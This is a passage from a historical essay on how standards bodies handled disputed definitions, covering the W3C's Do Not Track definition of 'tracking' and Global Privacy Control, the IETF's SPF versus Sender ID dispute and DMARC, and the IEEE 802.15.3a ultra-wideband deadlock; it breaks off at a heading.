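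*Peter Swire Brought In to Save Do Not Track Working Group Resigns*, in AdExchanger, reported that Swire left a few weeks later to join a White House review of intelligence and communications technology. On 17 September the DAA withdrew. In its letter, which the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), a privacy group, published in full in *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*, the DAA listed "tracking" among the basic terms that the group had never defined, and argued that the W3C was built to reach consensus on technology and not on public policy. The CDD called this an excuse, since the companies knew how their own tracking worked. That seems fair, but the DAA still needed a definition to know which parts of its members' business the standard would end.

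Mayer and the advertisers both questioned how the group decided that it had reached consensus. Mayer asked what the threshold for consensus was and whether a decision by the chairs counted as a decision of the group. Four days before the DAA left, Chris Mejia of the IAB asked, on behalf of the trade associations, whether the "least strong" objection meant the one with the weakest reasons or the one pressed least vigorously, and whose opinions counted. Swire replied to the DAA that people who lose on substance "often blame the procedure", and listed the months of work the group had spent on the industry's proposals. He also conceded that he no longer saw a path to a standard that both wings would actively support.

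Nick Doty and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the group while it was still at work. In *Internet Multistakeholder Processes and Techno-Policy Standards* (2013), they used the term "techno-policy standards" for technical specifications that also settle questions of public policy, and asked what makes it legitimate for a standards body to write them. For his doctoral thesis, *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards* (2020), Doty interviewed people who take part in standards work. He was also on the W3C's staff during the dispute and later edited the compliance document, so this research draws on inside knowledge but is not an outsider's account.

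The July decision achieved little partly because the chairs could overrule the advertisers' objections but could not give them a reason to comply. In a dispute about a protocol, a company that loses the argument often adopts the standard anyway, because its products have to work with everyone else's. An advertising network loses nothing technically by ignoring `DNT: 1`, since its ads still load.

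### The definition of December 2013

The remaining members went back to ISSUE-5 in the autumn. Brookman, who became co-chair that September alongside Carl Cargill of Adobe, had argued against defining "tracking" but acknowledged that the rest of the group overwhelmingly wanted a definition (Brookman, 2013). Mayer had also proposed in June that the group leave the word undefined and rely on the rules themselves (Doty, 2013). Singer (2013) compared the candidate definitions and preferred wording by Fielding that avoided the word "site", on the grounds that nobody minded data moving within the context of a single company.

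On 8 November the chairs put three options to the group, including Option C, which was to have no definition. Nick Doty explained on their behalf that they were looking for the option with the "least substantiated objections", not holding a vote. Option B met stronger objections than Option A because, Brookman wrote, the group had never meant the signal to stop first parties from collecting data. The chairs chose Option A, and Brookman (2013) confirmed the result on 17 December, almost 27 months after the group had opened the issue.

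Under the definition that both documents ended up with, a company tracks a user when it both collects data about that user's activity across several distinct contexts and keeps, uses or shares what it derives from that activity outside the context where the activity took place. A context is a set of resources controlled by one party or jointly by several. The table applies this definition and the two from July to the same practices.

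| Practice | June Draft | Industry text | Adopted definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper keeps a record of which of its own articles a subscriber opens | Tracking | Not tracking | Not tracking |
| An advertising network keeps a list of the pages a user visited on unrelated sites | Tracking | Tracking | Tracking |
| The network turns the list into interest scores and deletes the addresses | Tracking | Not tracking | Tracking |
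| A network shows a shop's ads to a past visitor of the shop on other sites | Tracking | Apparently not tracking | Tracking |
| One company combines data from its own email, video and search services | Tracking | Not tracking | Not tracking, if users can easily discover that the services belong together |
| A site matches an ad to the article on the screen and keeps nothing | Not tracking | Not tracking | Not tracking |

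The adopted wording kept the advocates' central demand, that tracking include profiles as well as lists of addresses. But it left out everything a large company does across its own services. Alan Chapell had already complained that the treatment of first and third parties would favour big first parties over their smaller competitors, which the definition did not address. Some of the difficulty had also shifted to the word "context". Two days after the chairs confirmed the definition, members were discussing whether they needed to define that word (ISSUE-240).

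### Closure

Once the group had defined the word, it could finish its drafts. Under W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), a third party that received `DNT: 1` could not link a user's activity across contexts unless the user consented or the data was permanently anonymous. Four uses were still allowed: limiting how often someone sees the same ad, billing and auditing, security, and debugging. Even for those, a company could not rely on unique identifiers if it had reasonable alternatives. First parties could carry on much as before, as long as they did not pass the data to third parties that could not have collected it themselves.

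Meanwhile, in March 2014, members had discussed removing the signal document's "hard dependency" on the compliance document. In the finished version, a server names whichever set of compliance rules it claims to follow, and it may even reply that it is disregarding the signal. This let the signal document advance separately. It became a Candidate Recommendation in August 2015, the stage at which the W3C invites developers to implement a specification, and the compliance document followed in April 2016. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2017) went further, stating that the group did "not plan to prescribe a specific approach/policy" for respecting the preference. Separating the documents had let the group avoid the dispute over meaning, but the group had also given up what the original charter was meant to guarantee.

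The group finally turned to European law. Its new charter focused largely on showing that the signal could manage consent to cookies under EU privacy rules. According to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), which appeared soon after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, all the major browsers could send the header. But sites were not acting on it. Yahoo had stopped honouring the signal in 2014 and Twitter in 2017. In its closing statements, the W3C judged that too few sites complied to justify continuing, but it gave no count. One draft of those statements blamed W3C members who were unwilling to implement the standard, while Wendy Seltzer of the W3C staff suggested that the problem was a lack of willing sites.

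On 17 January, Jia (2019) announced that the W3C would republish the signal specification as a Note, a document that does not carry its members' endorsement, because "adoption has not proceeded". The compliance document became a Note five days later. ISSUE-5, the dispute over the definition of "tracking", had held up the work for more than two years, but it had been settled for five years by the time the group closed. The standard failed anyway. The definition had given the companies that would have had to change their practices no new reason to do so.

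### Global Privacy Control: the same signal with a law behind it

In January 2014, while the group was still meeting, California began requiring websites to disclose how they respond to Do Not Track, but a site can comply by stating that it ignores the signal.

In October 2020 a coalition of privacy researchers, publishers and browser makers launched Global Privacy Control (GPC). Its header, `Sec-GPC: 1`, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track's, but statutes determine what a recipient has to do. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, residents can tell a business not to sell their personal information, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat a signal of this kind as a valid request. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored GPC.

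The Sephora case also depended on the meaning of a word. The company had let advertising and analytics firms collect data about its customers in return for services, and the attorney general counted this as a "sale" although the firms had paid no money for the data. Companies could still dispute definitions under the law, but an official could enforce one reading while the signal was in use, and losing the dispute was expensive.

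By 2026 about a dozen US states required businesses to honour opt-out signals. Colorado's requirement took effect in July 2024, and GPC is on the state's list of approved signals. The Colorado legislature also addressed the dispute that Internet Explorer 10 had started, requiring that a signal represent the user's own affirmative choice and not simply a default setting. From 1 January 2027 a California law will require browsers to offer users a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

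The W3C's Privacy Working Group, formed in 2024, has put Global Privacy Control (GPC) on the standards track. California had enforced the signal two years before the group formed. Because the specification leaves legal effects to each jurisdiction, its drafters can avoid most of the dispute that occupied the Do Not Track group. Drafters of preference signals for AI face a similar choice about whether to define legal effects. But where no statute applies, a site can ignore `Sec-GPC: 1` as freely as it could ignore `DNT: 1`.

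## IETF, 2004 to 2014: who is the "sender" of an email?

In 2004 an IETF working group split over which address identifies the sender of an email. The IETF picked neither, unlike the chairs of the Do Not Track group, who picked one definition and lost the companies that preferred another. It closed the working group, published both methods as experiments in 2006 and left mail server operators to choose between them. It did not publish a count of their choices until 2012.

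### One message, several senders

Mail servers pass messages to one another using a protocol called SMTP. The sending server gives its own name in a command called HELO, then uses a command called MAIL FROM to give an address where other servers should report delivery problems. Engineers call this the envelope address because it is sent separately from the message, and most readers never see it. The message has its own header, with a From line for the author and sometimes a Sender line for whoever sent it on the author's behalf. SMTP doesn't verify any of these names or addresses, so a spammer can fill in anyone's.

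Suppose Alice, who works at bank.example, writes to Bob's college address, and the college automatically forwards the message to Bob's home provider. When the college's server contacts the provider, the identities look like this:

| Identity | Where it appears | Value in the forwarded message |
|---|---|---|
| HELO name | SMTP command | `mail.college.example` |
| MAIL FROM | SMTP command | `alice@bank.example`, unless the college substitutes an address of its own |
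| From | Message header | `alice@bank.example` |
| Sender | Message header | Absent |
| Resent-From | Message header | `bob@college.example`, if the college adds this line |

In ordinary English, both Alice and the college sent this message. The ambiguity did little harm until engineers proposed that each domain list its legitimate mail servers in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. A record such as `v=spf1 +mx a:colo.example.com/28 -all` names the permitted servers and ends with `-all`, which rules out every other machine. The receiving server takes an address from the incoming mail, looks up the list for that address's domain, and checks whether the connecting machine is on it.

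The result depends on which address Bob's provider checks. If it checks an unchanged MAIL FROM, it consults bank.example's list, does not find the college's server there, and may reject a genuine message. If it checks Resent-From, it consults college.example's list and accepts the message. But if the college added no Resent-From line, the provider can only use From, and the check fails again.

Forwarders therefore had to take an extra step under either system. Lyon and Wong (2006) wrote in *Sender ID* that a forwarder must replace the envelope address to pass one check and add a header line to pass the other. They noted that some forwarders already added a suitable line, but most did not replace the envelope address.

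### MARID and its two proposals

The working group was called MARID, for "MTA Authorization Records in DNS" (an MTA is a mail server). Its charter, published by the IETF (2004), listed four candidate identities: HELO, MAIL FROM, From and Sender. The group first had to choose among them, after which the chairs would rule discussion of the others out of order. The group was due to submit a finished draft in August 2004. By June the charter page listed the discussion of identities as done, but the choice did not stay settled.

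One proposal was the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which developers outside the IETF had been working on since the summer of 2003. It checked MAIL FROM and, preferably, HELO. Domains began publishing SPF records that December, and by September 2004 at least 650,000 had done so under .com, .net and .org alone.

Microsoft had a separate scheme called Caller ID for E-Mail, which took the address from the message header. MARID combined its approach with SPF's record format under the name Sender ID. The header address became the "purported responsible address", or PRA, which Lyon (2006), in *Purported Responsible Address in E-Mail Messages*, designed to identify whoever most recently caused the message to be delivered. In simplified form, the receiving server looks for the following lines and uses the first it finds:

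1. Resent-Sender
2. Resent-From
3. Sender
4. From

Lyon, who worked for Microsoft, called the address "purported" because it shows only what the message claims about its origin.

A server receives MAIL FROM before the message, so it can refuse a forgery without accepting the contents. The PRA is closer to what the reader sees, and in simple mail it is the From address. But checking either one did not stop every forgery of the visible address. Lyon and Wong acknowledged that a message with a genuine Resent-From line and a forged From line would pass their check.

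At a meeting on 4 August 2004, Mark Lentczner, presenting the record-format draft, explained that most people publishing `v=spf1` records expected receivers to check MAIL FROM, not the PRA. Nobody objected to giving the new records a different label, and the next draft used `spf2.0`. A domain could then add a scope, writing `spf2.0/mfrom`, `spf2.0/pra` or both. At the same meeting, a participant complained that "submitter", the name of an SMTP extension for announcing the PRA early, had the wrong meaning. Harry Katz of Microsoft had no preference and asked for suggestions. The participants could change labels easily, but they still disagreed about which address receivers should check.

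The scopes let the group avoid choosing a single definition of "sender". In their *co-chair judgment of consensus related to last call period* of 11 September 2004, Marshall Rose and Andrew Newton found rough consensus for a record format with several scopes, and warned that any attempt to add a scope beyond "mailfrom" and "pra" would fail. One participant replied within hours that everyone agreed on "mailfrom" but not on "pra".

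### The patent licence

On 24 August, the day after last call began, Microsoft (2004) disclosed that it had unpublished patent applications covering the combination of the Sender ID and PRA documents. It offered a royalty-free licence to everyone who implemented them.

The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes the Apache web server and other open-source programs, refused to implement Sender ID on those terms. In an open letter quoted by Cover Pages (2004), it objected that the licence covered only compliant implementations, whereas an open-source licence lets anyone modify a program in any way. It added that Internet software often departs from its specification and that compliance is hard to measure. Newton (2004) had noted in August, in *on the topic of IPR*, that Qmail, one of the most popular mail servers, also had a licence unfriendly to open source. Qmail's popularity showed that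 such terms need not prevent adoption, but this did not help projects whose own licences conflicted with Microsoft's.

The licence and the choice of identity were separate problems, but each made the other harder to solve. Microsoft's disclosure concerned the PRA, so choosing MAIL FROM would also avoid the licence, although some participants suspected that the claims might reach further. The chairs found rough consensus that the group should not ignore the patent claims, and that it could not describe them because the applications were not public. They therefore advised against work on any alternative algorithm that the applications might reasonably cover. This ruled out the obvious compromise of picking an address from the header in a different way.

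### Why the IETF closed the group

On 22 September 2004 the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which oversees the IETF's working groups and approves their documents, announced that MARID was closing. The main reason, according to the IESG's *WG Action* (2004), was that participants had disagreed fundamentally from the outset about the nature of the record and how receivers should check it. Technical argument had not moved either side, and the available deployment data did not make one choice "obviously superior". The need to compare Microsoft's licence with those of existing mail servers had made the assessment harder. Compromises had failed because people reopened the issues that were supposed to be settled. The chairs and their supervising director decided it was better to try several proposals and review the experience than to "spin in place".

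Others gave the licence or Microsoft's conduct more weight. The French network engineer Bortzmeyer (2012), in *RFC 6686 : Resolution of The SPF and Sender ID Experiments*, accused Microsoft of intensely obstructing SPF to promote its own system. Yakov Shafranovich, in CircleID's *MARID is Dead*, thought that technical disputes from an earlier anti-spam research group had resurfaced and that the patent issue had made matters worse by distracting people.

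Shafranovich's account fits the evidence better. The disagreement about identities began before the disclosure and continued after the group closed, in an appeal that did not raise the licence. Better licence terms might still have helped, since the chairs said on 11 September that a change to the licence could significantly change the group's consensus.

### Two experiments that shared one set of records

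In June 2005 the IESG approved both systems for publication as Experimental RFCs. RFCs are a numbered series of documents that includes the IETF's standards, but Experimental RFCs are outside the standards track. The documents were published in April 2006: RFC 4405 on the SUBMITTER extension, RFC 4406 on Sender ID, RFC 4407 on the PRA and RFC 4408 on SPF. In a note in each, the IESG stated that there was no general technical consensus and invited the community to observe the results for two years.

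Sender ID also used SPF records. Its specification recommended that receivers treat a domain's `v=spf1` record as covering both MAIL FROM and the PRA if the domain had no `spf2.0` record. But Wong and Schlitt (2006), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in E-Mail*, advised against checking identities other than HELO and MAIL FROM against `v=spf1` records without the domain owner's explicit approval. Meng Weng Wong co-wrote both documents.

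Julian Mehnle appealed on behalf of the SPF project in August 2005. *Appeal* (Mehnle, 2005) argued that domain owners had published `v=spf1` records with only MAIL FROM and HELO in mind, and could not have known that someone would later apply them to the PRA. That use of the records first appeared in October 2004, in a draft submitted after MARID had closed.

One of Mehnle's examples was the outsourced newsletter. Suppose shop.example hires mailer.example to send its newsletter. The mailing company uses its own domain in MAIL FROM, puts the shop's address in From, and adds no Sender line. An SPF check consults mailer.example's list and passes. The PRA is the shop's address, so a Sender ID check consults the shop's `v=spf1` record, which lists only the shop's own servers, and fails. The shop could prevent this by publishing a second record, `spf2.0/pra ?all`, which makes the PRA check inconclusive,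 but it would first have to learn that a system it had never joined was using its record. Microsoft's *Sender authentication part 15*, a blog post on how Sender ID interprets SPF records, also acknowledged that the records were designed only for the envelope sender.

Mehnle asked for a small change to the text so that an old record would count for MAIL FROM only. In December 2005 the IESG (2005) found merit in the technical concerns and wrote that the conflict "would not be acceptable for a standards track specification", but it refused to make a substantive technical change to an experimental document. It added a warning that people relying on Sender ID might lose valid messages, and suggested that domains might publish both kinds of record. Mehnle then appealed to the Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals against the IESG. In March 2006 the IAB (2006) upheld the decision because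 it considered the disclaimer sufficient for an Experimental RFC.

Changing the label in August 2004 had been the right way to handle one term with two meanings, because an `spf2.0` record specified which address it covered. Sender ID's compatibility rule undid that by giving the old label the new meaning. Microsoft's side had a practical reason for the rule, since hundreds of thousands of `v=spf1` records already existed and very few `spf2.0` ones did.

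### What the measurements found

The two-year experiments with SPF and Sender ID ended in April 2008 without a verdict. The IESG had set no criteria for success and assigned nobody to collect data. In January 2009 a message to the IETF's mailing list, *Reclassifying Sender ID and SPF as Historic* (2009), proposed retiring both systems without deciding which had succeeded, but the draft that followed expired. *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012), published as RFC 6686 in July 2012, presented the evidence.

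Three organisations had looked up the DNS records of large sets of domains. They counted how many records began with `v=spf1`, how many began with `spf2.0`, and how many were stored in each DNS record type. Early SPF users had put their records in TXT, a general-purpose type for text. DNS experts later insisted on a dedicated type, number 99, which was named SPF although either system could use it.

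| | Cisco | The Trusted Domain Project | Hotmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains queried | 1,000,000 | 278,353 | 100,000 |
| Source of the domains | Alexa's list of the most visited | Email received by 23 hosts over 22 months | Live email traffic |
| Record in TXT | 397,511 | 156,894 | 46,221 |
| Record in type 99 | 6,627 | 2,876 | 954 |
| Records in both types | 6,603 | 2,689 | 1,383 |
| Beginning `v=spf1` | 395,659 | 149,985 | Not available |
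| Beginning `spf2.0` | 5,291 | 7,285 | Not available |

Hotmail's figures for type 99 contain an error, because the number of domains with both record types exceeds the total for one of the types. The error does not affect the overall result. About 40 per cent of the domains in Cisco's survey and 54 per cent of those in the Trusted Domain Project's had a `v=spf1` record, and fewer than 3 per cent in either survey had an `spf2.0` record.

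Other surveys covered software. A website promoting Sender ID, last updated in 2007, listed 13 commercial implementations and no free open-source ones. SPF's site listed six libraries and 22 mail servers with built-in support. The Trusted Domain Project contacted 484,980 mail servers, and 371,779 responded. Only 17,425 of those supported the SUBMITTER extension, and 97 per cent of these ran one product, McAfee's MXLogic.

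MAIL FROM and the PRA were the same address at least half the time, though the proportion varied considerably with the kind of mail each site received. The two checks can agree even when the addresses differ, for example if a newsletter uses two addresses at one domain. The comparison of results is the most relevant to MARID's dispute. When the Trusted Domain Project ran both checks on about 150,000 messages, they reached the same result, pass or fail, for more than 95 per cent. Microsoft's Hotmail ran the same comparison on billions of messages and found agreement in about 80 per cent.

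Kucherawy concluded that the experiments were over. SPF was about as widely deployed as many standards-track protocols, while Sender ID had no strong community of users. None of the data showed that using either identity substantially improved accuracy, and a lack of software had not decided the outcome. Kucherawy also judged that type 99 was used too little to be worthwhile. The plan for moving to it had been faulty because a domain could comply by publishing either type. A receiver that looked only for the other type would not find the domain's record, even though both had followed the rules.

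This settled which system people used, but it did not show that MAIL FROM was the better identity. The two checks disagreed on one message in five at Hotmail, and the rate of agreement does not show which was right when they differed. Kucherawy reported only anecdotal evidence that the differences had caused no significant operational problems, and explicitly declined to compare the systems technically because the email community had already done so through its choices.

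The count of `spf2.0` records probably also understates participation in Sender ID. Lyon and Wong had told ordinary domains to publish `v=spf1` if the same list served both checks, so a domain could take part in Sender ID without an `spf2.0` record. The surveys also could not measure how many receivers were checking the PRA. SPF had a large head start in 2006. People already relied on it, and the rival system had not shown enough advantage to justify switching. Those are reasonable grounds for a standard, even if they prove little about senders.

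### SPF becomes a standard, and DMARC adds the visible address

SPF joined the standards track in April 2014 as RFC 7208, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014). Kitterman kept the advice against applying `v=spf1` records to other identities and dropped the dedicated record type in favour of TXT. The 2006 document had listed six informal names for the envelope address, including "return path" and "bounce address". Kitterman chose "MAIL FROM" because it was commonly used and well defined. The IETF moved the three Sender ID documents to Historic status in February 2020, explaining in *Moving RFC 4405, RFC 4406, RFC 4407 (Sender-ID) to Historic* (2020) that SPF remained in widespread use and Sender ID did not.

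SPF did not protect the address that readers see. A criminal can register a domain, publish a valid SPF record for it, and use it in MAIL FROM, and the message will pass SPF even if the From line shows a bank's address.

DMARC, first published as an RFC in 2015, closes this gap by comparing domains. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) calls the domain in the From line the "Author Domain". A message passes if the Author Domain matches either a MAIL FROM domain validated by SPF or a signing domain validated by a cryptographic signature (DKIM). Under the default "relaxed" setting, the two domains need only belong to the same organisation, so foo.example.com matches news.example.com. The "strict" setting requires them to be identical. The domain owner can ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails, but receivers need not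 comply.

SPF cannot help Bob's forwarded message pass DMARC. If the college leaves MAIL FROM alone, the SPF check fails. If the college replaces it, SPF validates college.example, which does not match the domain of Alice's bank. But the message passes if the bank signed it and the college did not alter it, because the signature still validates bank.example.

Herr and Levine defended the choice of From, arguing that readers use it to identify the source and that it is the only identifier in the message itself that every message must have. DMARC keeps a separate name for each identity and tests whether two of them agree, so it doesn't need a single meaning for "sender".

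This choice caused problems for mailing lists. A list that adds a footer breaks the author's signature, so many lists now put their own address in the From line, as in "Example User via Example List". Dave Crocker, who had presented another proposal to MARID in 2004, tried again to separate the roles. His draft *DMARC Use of the RFC5322.Sender Header Field* (Crocker, 2020) would have let DMARC use the Sender line, but it expired in March 2021. Three months later, *Email Author Header Field* (Crocker, 2021), an Experimental RFC, proposed a new header line to preserve the original author's address.

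DMARC had been only an Informational RFC, although many mail operators used it. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), a revised version moved to the standards track on 20 May 2026 as RFC 9989, with two companion documents on reporting. It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of that track, and it still evaluates only one header address, From.

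## IEEE, 2003 to 2006: a disputed measurement in short-range radio

The two sides in the IEEE's task group 802.15.3a accepted the same limit on radio power but measured it differently. The group wanted a short-range radio fast enough to replace the cables between televisions, cameras and computers. Light Reading's *UWB in Limbo* (2003) gave the target as 110 megabits per second over 10 metres, more than a hundred times the speed of Bluetooth at the time. In at least nine ballots, no design won the 75 per cent approval that IEEE 802 requires for technical decisions, and the group gave up in January 2006.

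### Two designs for one weak signal

Both surviving proposals used ultra-wideband (UWB) radio, which spreads a weak signal over a wide range of frequencies. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had allowed unlicensed UWB devices in 2002. They share frequencies with satellite services, aircraft landing systems and weather radar, so the FCC capped their average power at −41.3 dBm (about 74 billionths of a watt) per megahertz.

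The first design, direct-sequence UWB (DS-UWB), fills one very wide band at once. According to the FCC's *Petition for Waiver of the Part 15 UWB Regulations* (2005), its lower band ran from 3.1 to 4.85 GHz. The transmitter sends each piece of data as a coded sequence of up to 24 pulses, and a receiver that knows the code adds up their energy. XtremeSpectrum pioneered the design. Motorola bought the company's assets, which then passed to Freescale, Motorola's former chip division.

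The other design, multiband OFDM (MB-OFDM), hops between narrower bands, each 528 MHz wide. It divides its data among many parallel tones, as Wi-Fi does. It sends a burst lasting 242 nanoseconds in one band, then moves to the next. With three bands, it returns to the same one every 937.5 nanoseconds. Intel and Texas Instruments led the alliance behind it, which represented about 160 companies by 2005. *Ultrawideband task group agrees to disagree* (Mannion, 2006) also lists the chip firms Staccato, Wisair and Alereon among the backers.

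### Hopping or standing still

The FCC's 2002 order required testers to stop a transmitter's hopping before measuring its average power. Suppose a transmitter spends a third of its time in each of three bands. Its average power in any one band is then a third of what it emits while it is there, which is 4.8 decibels less (10 × log₁₀ 3 = 4.8). The two ways of testing give different results for the same device:

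| Power while in a band, per MHz | Average in that band while hopping | Test with hopping stopped | Test while hopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 billionths of a watt | 74 | Fails by 4.8 dB | Passes exactly |
| 74 billionths of a watt | 25 | Passes exactly | Passes with 4.8 dB to spare |

The actual gap was larger because MB-OFDM also pauses between bursts, transmitting in a given band for only 242 of every 937.5 nanoseconds, about a quarter of the time. The FCC put the difference at 5.9 dB.

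The disputed measurement decided whether MB-OFDM could reach the target range of 10 metres. *Monterey Meeting Minutes* (Wineinger, 2005) records its proposers' simulations, which gave a range of 11 to 12 metres at 110 megabits per second in four models of indoor conditions. With a third of the power, the range would fall to about 7 metres, well short of the target, if the signal weakens with the square of the distance. Asked whether the design would still reach 10 metres if the FCC insisted on stopping the hops, its supporters answered that they had to wait for the FCC.

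The hopping side argued that the limit applied to average power and that a transmitter with its hopping stopped produces a signal no customer's device would send. The other side argued that a satellite receiver tuned to one band would receive the bursts at full strength. James Zyren, a task group member, argued that, by the hopping side's reasoning, a designer could divide the spectrum into 100 channels and transmit in each in turn at 100 times the permitted level, reaching nearly the power of Bluetooth across the whole UWB range.

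### The ballots

The group first voted on which design to take forward, and the winner then needed 75 per cent in a confirmation vote. If it failed, opponents gave their reasons, the proposers answered them and the group voted again. After a second failure, both designs were eligible again.

| Meeting | Design up for confirmation | Yes | No | Yes, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, September 2003 | MB-OFDM | – | – | 59 |
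| Albuquerque, November 2003 | MB-OFDM | 96 | 69 | 58 |
| Monterey, January 2005 | DS-UWB | 82 | 70 | 54 |
| Monterey, later the same day | DS-UWB | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| Atlanta, March 2005 | DS-UWB | 86 | 66 | 57 |
| Cairns, May 2005 | MB-OFDM | 44 | 36 | 55 |
| Vancouver, November 2005 | MB-OFDM | 56 | 49 | 53 |

The Singapore percentage comes from EE Times' *IEEE 802.15.3a proposal postponed till November* (2003). MB-OFDM also failed in July 2003 and March 2004. In *Report on the unresolved no comments for the MERGED PROPOSAL #1* (2004), Heberling and Gifford, who both worked for Freescale, counted about 531 objections from three of MB-OFDM's confirmation attempts.

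Each design won more than half the votes when it was up for confirmation, but neither came close to the required 75 per cent. In Albuquerque, 42 of the 165 votes were enough to block confirmation, and opponents cast 69. The winner of the selection vote also changed between meetings, with MB-OFDM winning by 89 to 65 in Albuquerque, DS-UWB by 65 to 53 in Monterey, and MB-OFDM by 45 to 41 in Cairns.

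Miller (2003), in *Albuquerque Meeting Minutes*, recorded the opponents' reasons. More than half of the 69 opponents mentioned the FCC's rules or regulatory approval, and several promised to reconsider if the FCC confirmed in writing that MB-OFDM was legal. Others complained about royalties, immature chips or poor performance when several networks overlapped. Jon Adams had set up a demonstration of interference in a hotel room. Five people, including John Barr of Motorola, cited the stopped-hop rule in identical sentences. That suggests coordination, though people who agree may also share a text. By January 2005 the chair, Bob Heile, had introduced anonymous ballots, citing block voting as one of the main reasons.

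### The waiver of March 2005

The MB-OFDM alliance asked the FCC in August 2004 to let it test its transmitters while they hopped, arguing that it was unclear whether procedures designed for pulsed signals applied to them. Cingular Wireless and satellite companies objected, and one satellite group warned of an almost fourfold increase in power. Freescale also opposed the request, but said any waiver should cover every UWB design.

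The FCC granted the waiver on 10 March 2005 and agreed in part with each camp. It said the 2002 order had been "quite clear" about stopping the hops, so the no-voters had read the rule correctly. But it had imposed the rule only because nobody had yet proposed a way to measure a hopping signal or studied its interference. Since then, the agency that manages the federal government's frequencies had concluded that testing with hopping on was more meaningful. In the alliance's tests, a transmitter had to be within 20 feet of a satellite dish to interfere with it. The FCC concluded that a hopping signal interfered no more than the pulsed signals for which it had set the limit. It acknowledged that the full 5.9 dB would matter for a receiver with no background noise and no tolerance for errors, but considered such a receiver unrealistic.

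Under the waiver, testers measure power with the device "operating in its normal mode", hopping between bands. A device that meets the limit with three bands exceeds it by 2.9 dB if it drops to two and keeps the same burst power, so the FCC required compliance in every mode the device could use. To decide whether a device counted as ultra-wideband, the FCC kept the old method of measuring with the hopping stopped, which is reasonable because that test serves a different purpose.

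The FCC also granted Freescale's request to have DS-UWB devices tested in normal use. These devices send data in packets and, according to Freescale, rarely transmit for more than a quarter of the time, but testers had been measuring them as if they transmitted continuously. Both designs could now be tested in normal use and so transmit at higher power. TV Technology's *FCC Again Rejects Petitions from C-band Users to Restrict UWB Device Emissions* reported that the FCC later rejected petitions from Cingular and the satellite industry to withdraw the waiver.

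### Whether the waiver changed votes

The task group met in Atlanta four days after the ruling. *Atlanta Meeting Minutes* (Wineinger, 2005) records that Roberto Aiello, speaking for MB-OFDM, told members that the waiver had removed the main reason for voting against the design. Matt Welborn of Freescale now said that the old test had "artificially penalized all UWB devices", and presented a plan for sending DS-UWB data in shorter bursts at ten times the power or more. Someone asked why the DS-UWB side had taken two years to see the value of the change. The answer was that it had wanted a broad FCC ruling or none.

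Support for MB-OFDM did not rise after the waiver. It won 58 per cent of the vote in Albuquerque in November 2003 and 55 per cent in Cairns in May 2005, the first vote after the waiver. Attendance at Cairns was low, so individual votes are better evidence than the percentages. *Cairns, Australia Meeting Minutes* (McInnis, 2005) includes the roll call, which shows that 18 of the 69 people who had opposed MB-OFDM in Albuquerque voted again. Fifteen still voted no, and at least nine of these had cited the FCC's rules in 2003. Three voted yes. Two of them, Rick Alfvin and James Gilb, had named FCC compliance as a concern, so the ruling may have persuaded them. Most of the nine had also listed other objections, so they could still vote no consistently with what they had said in 2003.

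An earlier ruling would probably not have won MB-OFDM enough votes. It needed 28 more in Albuquerque, and only about 15 opponents gave regulatory approval as their sole reason or sole condition. Winning all of them over would have raised its share to about 67 per cent.

In Vancouver that November, Charles Razzell of Philips was due to answer the written objections from the previous vote on MB-OFDM, but there were none. The group voted anyway, and 49 people voted no. *Vancouver Meeting Minutes* (Rasor, 2005) records some confusion over whether the chairs had ever asked for objections, but the group had also invited objections at the start of that week. Under the task group's procedure, a vote counted whether or not the voter explained it.

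The measurement dispute was real, and it gave people with no stake in either design a good reason to hold back in 2003. But the deadlock outlasted the waiver because of the commercial contest. Aiello said in Cairns that companies become less willing to start again once they have invested in chips, and that more than 16 companies were making MB-OFDM products. The two years spent waiting for a ruling had therefore made compromise harder.

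### Failed compromises and withdrawal

Since March 2004 the DS-UWB side had repeatedly proposed a standard containing both designs, with a simple shared signal to help the two kinds of device avoid interfering with each other. A motion that month to have a committee examine the idea failed by 54 votes to 62, according to IEEE 802.15 minutes (2004). In January 2005 a straw poll favoured combining the designs as equal options by 45 to 13, but Anuj Batra, the MB-OFDM proposal's author of record, refused. Batra argued that a proposal belonged to its authors until it reached 75 per cent support. This gave each camp a veto over any merger, and each also had enough votes to block the other's design. Batra also said that Barr had turned down an offer from the MB-OFDM side. Welborn recalled an offer that would have made MB-OFDM mandatory and DS-UWB optional.

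Barr tried again in Vancouver with a plan that made MB-OFDM mandatory in the lower frequencies and DS-UWB in the higher ones. One member asked whether dividing the market would raise antitrust problems, and the chair ruled that the group could not discuss the question. The plan lost 27 to 34.

In January 2006, the task group voted almost unanimously to end the project, and the full 802.15 working group unanimously agreed. Heile (2006), in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, described the process as "in total deadlock", with one alliance willing to accept a joint proposal and the other holding enough votes to block it. Heile added that it was probably too early for a standard because rules outside the United States were still unsettled. The project's authorisation would have expired that December anyway. In a joint statement quoted in RCR Wireless News' *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony*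 (2006), the two camps said they would leave the choice to the market.

The 75 per cent rule did not make this outcome inevitable. At the same Hawaii meeting, the group working on 802.11n, a faster version of Wi-Fi, unanimously accepted a compromise draft, as Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) reported.

### What reached the shops

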